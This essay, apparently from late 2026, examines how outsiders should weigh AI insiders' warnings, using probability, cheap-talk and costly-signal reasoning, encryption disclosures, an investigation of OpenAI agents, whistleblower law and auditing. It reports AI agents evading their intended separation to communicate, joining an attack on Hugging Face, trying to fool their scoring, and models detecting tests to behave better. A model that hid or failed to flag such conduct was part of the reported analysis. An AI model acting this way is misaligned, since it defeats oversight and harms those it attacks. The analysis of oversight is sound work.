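He thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who distrusts them will find a different expert with different credentials. Applying the criteria makes neither person more reliable unless they trusted the right institutions to begin with. He would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to find and charlatans get less attention.

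Levy is persuasive about long public disputes in which one side has money and a reason to confuse people. That side can imitate whatever signs the public looks for, since fluent argument, impressive titles and long lists of supporters are fairly easy to produce.

Levy is less persuasive about outsiders who want only a better estimate. He asks whether a layperson can reliably pick the right expert, but a senator doesn't have to pick one, and even a weak check can justify a small change in the senator's estimate. If someone designed the evidence to pass the check, however, the likelihood ratio could be 1 or lower, in which case passing should not make the senator more confident in the expert's claim.

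Track records hold up best against Levy's objection, provided the experts recorded their predictions in advance and anyone could see the outcome. Levy accepts that such records can be useful, but says the disputes they can settle don't usually last. That is often true of disputes over a single prediction, but a forecaster's record on settled questions can still help outsiders judge an open question of the same kind.

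Outsiders can also spot some of the dependence between experts. Without training in machine learning, they can notice that two people work for the same company or are describing the same incident. A reporter could call ten of the letter's signatories and ask what they had seen for themselves and what they had heard from colleagues. If the ten worked at different companies and described different observations, their accounts would be better evidence than another thousand signatures.

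## How far should one insider's warning change an outsider's mind?

Six weeks after the open letter came out, one employee got far more attention than all its signatories had. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The first of his seven posts had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

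### What Coxon claimed and what he gave up

In posts reprinted by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people admitted more fear in private than to the press. He wrote that many OpenAI staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but kept going because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

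Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, but little of that time was at Anthropic. He said four months in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, while TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which would make it about two. Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) records the political scientist Ian Bremmer's surprise that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". The short stay is a reason to give less weight to Coxon's description of Anthropic's culture, but not to his knowledge of how companies train models.

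Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios that he left two months too early. He kept his equity in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future.

That admission makes the accusation in his first post narrower than it sounds. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he didn't report that Anthropic had skipped a test or hidden a result. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on it, and that he didn't think private companies should be making this decision alone.

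### The replies

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of Coxon's former colleagues who quickly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

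Marks was speaking for himself, not the company, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that Amodei's own plan for slowing down didn't include halting the training of new models.

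Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal connection to Silicon Valley, was appalled by all of them. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that "AI" is much too broad a name for the danger. The systems that broke into real companies that summer were agents. An agent is an ordinary computer program that sends a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats the process with the new situation.

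Millions of programmers use agents without anything alarming happening. According to Newport, the hazardous ones had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on which suggestions the program would carry out, and up to several days to run unsupervised. He thinks companies should stop making this kind of agent more powerful. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are more uneven and limited than company announcements suggest.

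Newport's description supplies a detail that another critic had found missing. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and vulnerability of whatever is exposed to it. In these warnings everyone is exposed, but the hazard is only "AI", which Benthall considers far too imprecise for a discussion of extinction.

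Anyone with some technical training can check Newport's account of how agents work, but his doubt about superintelligence is a forecast. Outsiders who expected AI progress to run out have had a poor record since 2022. He may also be too optimistic that the companies could give up these agents and lose almost nothing, since the ability to work for days without supervision is useful for large software projects too.

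### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can learn from such a message depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

Suppose a technology's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a government wants its precautions to match the danger. A researcher knows the true level but always wants 10 points more precaution than the government does. If the government believed the exact numbers the researcher reported, a researcher who knew the level was 40 would say 50. The government would learn to subtract 10, the researcher would start adding 20, and the government could soon learn nothing from the numbers.

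The researcher can still honestly say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The government then prepares for 15 or 65, the average of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, the researcher wants precautions of 40, which is 25 away from both, so neither word is better. The researcher does better by saying "low" below 30 and "high" above it. With a bias of 10, the researcher can communicate at most two categories. With a bias of 25 or more, the government can learn nothing from what the researcher says.

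Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is close to cheap talk, because nobody can check what he believes and stating the number commits him to nothing. If he wants more caution than the public does, outsiders can still learn from his post that he thinks the danger is high, but they shouldn't make much of the difference between his 10% and somebody else's 5%.

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. Suppose that resigning to warn the public about a technology costs an employee $1 million in shares and brings publicity worth $300,000. An employee who thought the technology was safe would lose $700,000 by resigning, so would stay, but one who thought it might kill everybody could easily accept that loss. The resignation is therefore evidence that the employee believes the warning and isn't just seeking publicity.

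Coxon's resignation was a signal of this kind. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, and he could have kept some of his shares by waiting two months. But he still had his OpenAI equity, and pretraining researchers don't usually have trouble finding work. He also gained an audience for what he hopes to do next, which is to tell people what the future with AI will look like, as *AI 2027* did. Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI was a costlier signal, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by leaving.

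Coxon's OpenAI shares are little reason to suspect a hidden motive. They would probably lose value if his warning led to strict rules or a ban on improving models, and he criticised OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's.

Giving up money is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, was sincere enough to spend about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements wrongly announcing that Judgement Day would begin on 21 May.

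Some invented numbers show how much sincerity can add. Suppose a researcher comes to fear a technology 60% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. If the researcher says only what they believe, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises an outsider's estimate of danger from 10% to 18%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the researcher is someone who would give the warning whatever they believed. The ratio is then

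(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.8 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.2

and the estimate rises only to 12%. A large sacrifice can justify moving from 12% to 18%. No sacrifice, however large, can justify going above 18%, because honest researchers in this example are often mistaken.

### One resignation among 5,000 employees

Even an outsider who is sure Coxon was sincere has to consider how many other people could have resigned in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees, roughly as many as Anthropic had in September 2026. Each has a 0.1% chance of quitting in alarm during the year if the danger is real, and a 0.02% chance if it isn't, because some people will become frightened anyway.

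If an outsider had picked one employee in advance, perhaps a level-headed engineer whose judgement they trusted, and that engineer then quit, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1 divided by 0.02, or 5. That would raise a 10% estimate of danger to 36%.

Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Coxon before he resigned. If a different employee had quit with the same message, the public would have heard about that person instead. The evidence is therefore that at least one of 5,000 people quit:

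chance if the danger is real = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

chance if it is not = 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, which raises the estimate from 10% to 15%. The resignation might look the same in both cases, with the same sacrifice and the same words, but it is weaker evidence in the second because so many people could have resigned.

"At least one" could mean one person or fifty, so an outsider can learn more from the exact number. The table uses the same invented rates.

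| People who quit in alarm that year | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 37% | 0.09 | 1% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18% | 0.46 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 6.1% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.3% | 57 | 86% |

At these rates, an average of five people a year would quit if the danger were real, and one if it were not. If only one person quits, the outsider should become less worried, because the other 4,999 stayed. Five departures would be strong evidence of danger, though weaker than the table suggests if the first resignation encouraged the others. Coxon urged researchers at the AI companies to consider whether to carry on as before, so if five had quit the following week, their departures would not have been independent evidence.

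One resignation is strong evidence only if such resignations are rare, and nobody has measured how often people quit in alarm. Employees who would lose shares and friends by quitting may hardly ever do it. If both rates were 20 times lower, most years would pass without an alarmed departure whether or not the danger was real. The news that somebody had quit would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, almost as high as the ratio for the engineer picked in advance.

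By September 2026, insiders' public warnings about AI safety were no longer very rare. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least five notable departures or group statements about safety from the leading AI companies since 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. An outsider who had followed those cases could have predicted another resignation before long, and had already taken account of much of the evidence it could provide.

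Leike's post got about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's audience was far larger, but as Lichtenberg points out, that doesn't make his claim more credible. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, whether it is true or false. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Coxon's timing helped too, since the public had turned against the industry's data centres that year. He had also spoken to the press beforehand. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. This is normal for anybody with a message to spread, and it doesn't affect whether the message is true.

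### Evidence that would count for more

Agreement with a warning is most informative when it comes from someone whose interests or opinions give them reason to reject it. Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic would publicly endorse a warning like Coxon's 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An investor who had always mocked such warnings might endorse one only 10% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 10.

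On this reasoning, Hubinger's and Marks's agreement that AI could kill everyone should count for fairly little. Safety teams attract people who are already worried, and Anthropic's leaders had been saying similar things for years. Hubinger's remark that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence should count for more, because it was embarrassing for his employer shortly before a sale of shares, and because he would know if a plan existed.

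Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd. Pachocki works for a rival, but the two companies build similar products under similar pressures, and each would welcome a slowdown by the other. Their interests aren't opposed in the way that an oil company's and a solar company's are.

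Newport is closer to an opposed witness. He considers the insiders' talk of extinction deranged and thinks a kind of religious belief in superintelligence drives the companies. Yet he wants the companies to stop building unpredictable agents, and he agrees with Coxon that they are doing so recklessly. An outsider should have more confidence in that limited claim than in the parts of the warning that only insiders support.

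Checkable claims would also count for more. If Coxon had said that a particular team released a model on a particular day without finishing a required test, an investigator could have checked the records. Even before anyone did, the claim would have carried some weight, because a person who invented it would expect to be caught. Coxon's posts contain almost no claims this specific. Axios calls the warnings from Anthropic's researchers vague and impossible to validate, though its columnists still think it would be reckless to ignore them.

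Coxon's statement that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves some weight for a similar reason. He could have hinted at a scandal and didn't, which makes him more believable on other matters. The statement is also mild evidence in Anthropic's favour, though a pretraining researcher who stayed for a few months could easily have missed a problem on another team.

### What inside access adds to each claim

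Physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro (2026) suggests in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* asking whether an insider is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or giving a personal probability. Coxon's warning combines claims about what models do now, what his colleagues believe and what will happen by 2030. His access helps much more with some of these claims than with others.

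Insiders' access helps them most in judging what models do now. Coxon told Axios that models detect when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. He used the models every day, and outside testers with enough access can check whether he is right. A model that detects a test may behave better during it. Suppose a harmless model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't detect the test and 90% if it does. A pass is then nearly five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one that doesn't detect the test, but only 1.06 times as likely as from a dangerous one that does, so the test is almost useless in the second case.

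Even so, an outsider who believes Coxon about this needn't worry much about the coding tool in their own office. According to Newport, OpenAI searched tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no serious incidents. Those agents had limits that the agents involved in the summer's break-ins lacked.

Access also helped Coxon learn what his colleagues believed, since he could hear what they said when no reporter was present. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a *Time* interview that appears in The Bhutanese, he said he had discussed his decision with many of them and found broad agreement that the industry's course was seriously risky. He said they stayed because of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race would happen with or without them. Hubinger's and Marks's posts support his account of what people at Anthropic think, whether or not those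 people are right.

But "the people building AI" is too broad a group. Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't thought hard about the stakes. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most employees of the AI companies still expected to steer AI without greatly damaging society. Someone can also believe that AI "could" kill everybody while thinking it very unlikely. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. An outsider who already knew those figures would have learned from Hubinger mainly that a senior person at a leading company says much the same.

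Marks's remark about seniority is more interesting, because senior employees generally know more of their company's secrets. If learning those secrets makes people more afraid, outsiders should be more afraid too. But the people who have been at Anthropic longest joined when it was a small company founded by people worried about AI, so they may have been more afraid to begin with.

Coxon's worry began before he had any inside access. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could threaten humanity's existence, while he was at school. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the prediction preposterous and blames the atmosphere inside the companies. That atmosphere can't fully explain Coxon's worry, because he had read the argument as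 a teenager. But he then spent three years making models more capable, so something later made him take the danger more seriously.

Coxon told *Time* that he had concluded from several developments, rather than any single breakthrough, that AI progress was speeding up and wasn't under control. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent results in mathematics, where OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Both had been in the news, so a careful newspaper reader had much of the same evidence.

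Inside access therefore adds least to the claim about 2030. Buck Shlegeris guessed that working inside an AI company gives about two and a half months of extra foresight, and Coxon was looking ahead more than four years. Coxon's experience of pretraining is a good reason to believe him if he says the next models will be much stronger. But extinction would take several further steps, such as the failure of safeguards, and Davila Montenegro argues that each step needs its own argument. A pretraining researcher knows little more about most of these steps than an outside expert does.

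Coxon and Hubinger also agree less than they appear to. Axios introduced the posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, to 2036. If he spread a 10% risk evenly over that time, his estimate for extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

An outsider who had already read about the Hugging Face attack and the mathematical results should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 only slightly after Coxon's resignation. Someone who hadn't heard about either has good reason to raise theirs more, mostly because of the attack and the results.

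## What should be done about a warning that cannot yet be checked?

An outsider who thinks Jacob Coxon is probably wrong about extinction by 2030 may still have good reason to support precautions against it. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Whether to act on a warning depends on how likely the danger is, how large the loss would be, and how burdensome the precaution would be.

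### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss it prevents > cost

with the loss and the cost in the same units. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a precaution would prevent half of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 × 0.5 = 1. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 1, even for someone who is 98% sure that the harm will never happen.

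The lowest probability at which a precaution is worthwhile is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The table shows this probability for four responses to a warning about AI, using invented costs and effects and a loss of 100.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Outside safety tests | 0.6 | 20% | 3% |
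| Six-month delay | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| Ban on stronger models | 45 | 90% | 50% |

Someone who puts the danger at 4% and someone who puts it at 15% should both support the reports and the tests and oppose the delay and the ban. A warning that raises someone's estimate from 4% to 15% therefore shouldn't change which measures they support, but one that raises it from 2% to 4% should.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Google researcher Gidney (2026) reasons similarly about quantum computers. He doesn't think a machine that can break today's encryption is likely to exist within a few years. But he gives it more than a 10% chance, and thinks that is reason enough for anyone whose job is security to act. Enrico Fermi had treated a 10% chance of a chain reaction as a reason not to worry about it.

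### Three objections

The 2% is usually a guess, and so is the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent. If the probability, the loss and the share could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. In the first example, somebody who can only place the probability between 0.1% and 10% would calculate a benefit of anywhere from 0.05 to 5. The rule then gives a clear answer only if the precaution costs less than 0.05 or more than 5. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a legislator who rejects a measure that would be worth its cost at a 1% chance of harm is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

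Very large losses cause a different problem, because even a tiny chance of one can seem to justify expensive precautions. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. The same year, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions about extreme warming, the expected loss from climate change is infinite, so society should pay almost any price to reduce it. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions.

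Tiny chances of enormous losses can also appear on both sides of a decision. Slowing AI down might delay a cure for the next plague or let a more reckless country take the lead. When the probabilities are around one in a million, nobody can tell which is larger, so they are a poor basis for policy. This argument doesn't apply to a danger with a few per cent chance of happening, which is as likely as many things people insure against.

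The third objection is that people tire of taking precautions. Someone who acts on every 2% danger will have done so needlessly about 49 times in 50. The rule counts the burden of each precaution but not its effect on how people treat the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation larger, expected deaths were 12–29% higher.

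The rule can include this cost. If K is the damage that a false alarm does to trust, the cost of the precaution has to be below

probability × loss × share prevented − (1 − probability) × K

When K is 0.5, the precaution in the first example is worth taking only if it costs less than about 0.5, instead of 1. Officials can keep K low by giving the odds at the start, since people who have heard "one in fifty" have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. Measures the public hardly notices, such as better record-keeping, reduce trust very little.

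### Paying for a check

An outsider can often pay to find out more before deciding. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a precaution that would halve the loss costs 3. The precaution is too expensive at 2%, because it would save only 1 on average. A check costing 0.2 would show whether the danger is real.

| Response | Expected cost, including any losses |
|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 |
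| Take the precaution at once | 3 + 0.02 × 50 = 4.00 |
| Check first, and act only if the danger is real | 0.2 + 0.02 × (3 + 50) = 1.26 |

Even a check that missed 20% of real dangers and raised false alarms about 10% of harmless systems would be better than ignoring the warning, with an expected loss of about 1.74.

A check is useful only if some result would change the decision, and it may come too late if the danger is close. In that case, a temporary precaution can allow time for the check. Delaying the Challenger launch by a few days, for example, would have let the engineers collect the temperature records they lacked. AI safety tests are also weaker as checks because models can recognise them.

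### Secret evidence about encryption

A warning is harder to check when the people who give it won't show their evidence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They said that the public faced no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

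The public had just heard two weeks of rumours on the same subject, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system, as Martin reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the post-quantum standards, but it was only theoretical because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies had unpublished discoveries of this kind.

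On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting encryption now in use, and it urged the most sensitive American networks to move to the new standards faster. Anyone who had already dismissed the whole story as hype was wrong.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

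The agencies' support is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, because both agencies employ cryptographers and neither sells AI. But the agencies aren't fully independent of each other, and Martin's article doesn't say whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics or accepted the NSA's assessment. The companies also don't say in their statement whether they both found the same weakness.

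Both companies also brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, since anyone can see which encryption a public website uses.

An outsider should therefore be nearly certain that the weaknesses exist but much less sure how serious they are, because everybody who knows the details has a reason to avoid panic and the agencies responded differently. The NSA wants the most sensitive networks to speed up their switch immediately, while the NCSC pointed organisations to its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. Most organisations can act without knowing how serious the weaknesses are. They already needed to switch because of quantum computers, and doing so earlier is a fairly cheap precaution.

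Unclear warnings also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages from the government and the industry left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. One US official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

### Proving a claim without showing the method

The companies might have been able to offer stronger evidence without giving away their methods. If an attack works in practice, a sceptic can create a new secret key and challenge the company to find it. An attack that is still too slow, or that needs a quantum computer nobody has built, can't pass this test. In that case, the company may still be able to offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it.

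In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning about the encryption that protects most cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that a future quantum computer could break this encryption in minutes with about a twentieth of the hardware researchers had thought necessary. Google kept the crucial part of the attack secret. A program ran that part on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. The proof showed that the program had produced those results.

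The program had mistakes, though. Less than three weeks later, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a forged proof that Google's software accepted. The forgery appeared to use none of the most demanding quantum operations, because the firm had found a way to stop the program counting them. Google corrected its software, and the mistakes didn't affect its scientific claims. But anyone who accepted the original proof was probably trusting Google's programmers more than they realised.

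About two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published a method he had developed with the help of Google's earlier papers, which needed similar computing resources. This confirmed the claim and ended the secrecy. Gidney, who had made the original discovery, now thinks researchers should publish such work openly. He argues that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem and assures them that a solution exists. If he is right, the December statement may have helped attackers a little, even though it contained no technical details.

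### Proofs that a computer can check

Outsiders need far less trust when somebody can state a claim as a theorem. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's community certified it the next day, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for any step.

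People still have to trust the checking software and make sure the theorem means what they think it means. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, warns that checking the meaning often takes a human expert when the theorem is about an attack on encryption. This check is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for generations.

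Some attacks can be checked by running them, without a proof. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The attack recovers the secret key from a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can run the code to confirm that it works.

Nobody knows how to write "this AI system will stay under human control" as a theorem, but some narrower claims can be written that way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. If companies agreed to limit which models they use, inspectors might use such proofs to check compliance, though the proofs wouldn't show that the permitted models were safe.

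### Six days inside OpenAI

When the evidence for a warning can't be turned into a proof, someone has to inspect it directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and learned things that nobody could have discovered from outside. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the software scored their work so that they could fool it.

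OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse records that were far too long to read. One of those models had taken part in the attack, and in at least one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

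The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set. They then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched their records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other investigators who have to rely on a company's files could use the same method. The report also begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

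Some readers still objected to the word "independent". A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access, and called for powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some editing decisions.

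The critics are right about the terms, but rejecting the report would leave the public with little except OpenAI's own account. The report's main findings are easier to believe because they embarrass OpenAI, which had the right to edit it. The investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

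### Protecting people who report

Investigators work faster when employees can tell them where to look. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the dispute was over his contact with METR, and this gives other employees a reason to be careful about talking to investigators.

In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, 13 signatories asked companies not to silence criticism through contracts, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. The letter drew attention to this gap, but no court can enforce its requests.

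California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an accident that could kill more than 50 people. Late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address serious safety risks, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Coxon worked on pretraining and might not have qualified, although other California law protects employees in general who report violations.

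SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, which suggests that a company could build very capable models, keep them all below that threshold and not be covered by the law. Congress could also override the law, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one proposal that might do so.

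Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide, including those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it. In September, three other AI bills had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass Grassley's bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

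Even a strong law may not help an employee who can't prove why they lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's rules against retaliation were due to cover such reports from August 2026. The channel is most useful when a company has broken a particular duty, such as the duty to assess the risks of a powerful model. An employee in San Francisco could send a report, but European law probably wouldn't protect their job.

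All these measures help a claim reach someone who can investigate it, so they do little for a forecast about 2030.

### Outside auditors

Auditors could look for problems without waiting for an employee to complain. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what standards to apply.

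An auditor can find out whether a company ran the safety tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but not whether those tests would catch a dangerous model, because that is still an open scientific question.

Much will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The companies in the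 White House agreement are due to hire their own auditors, as the factories did before the experiment.
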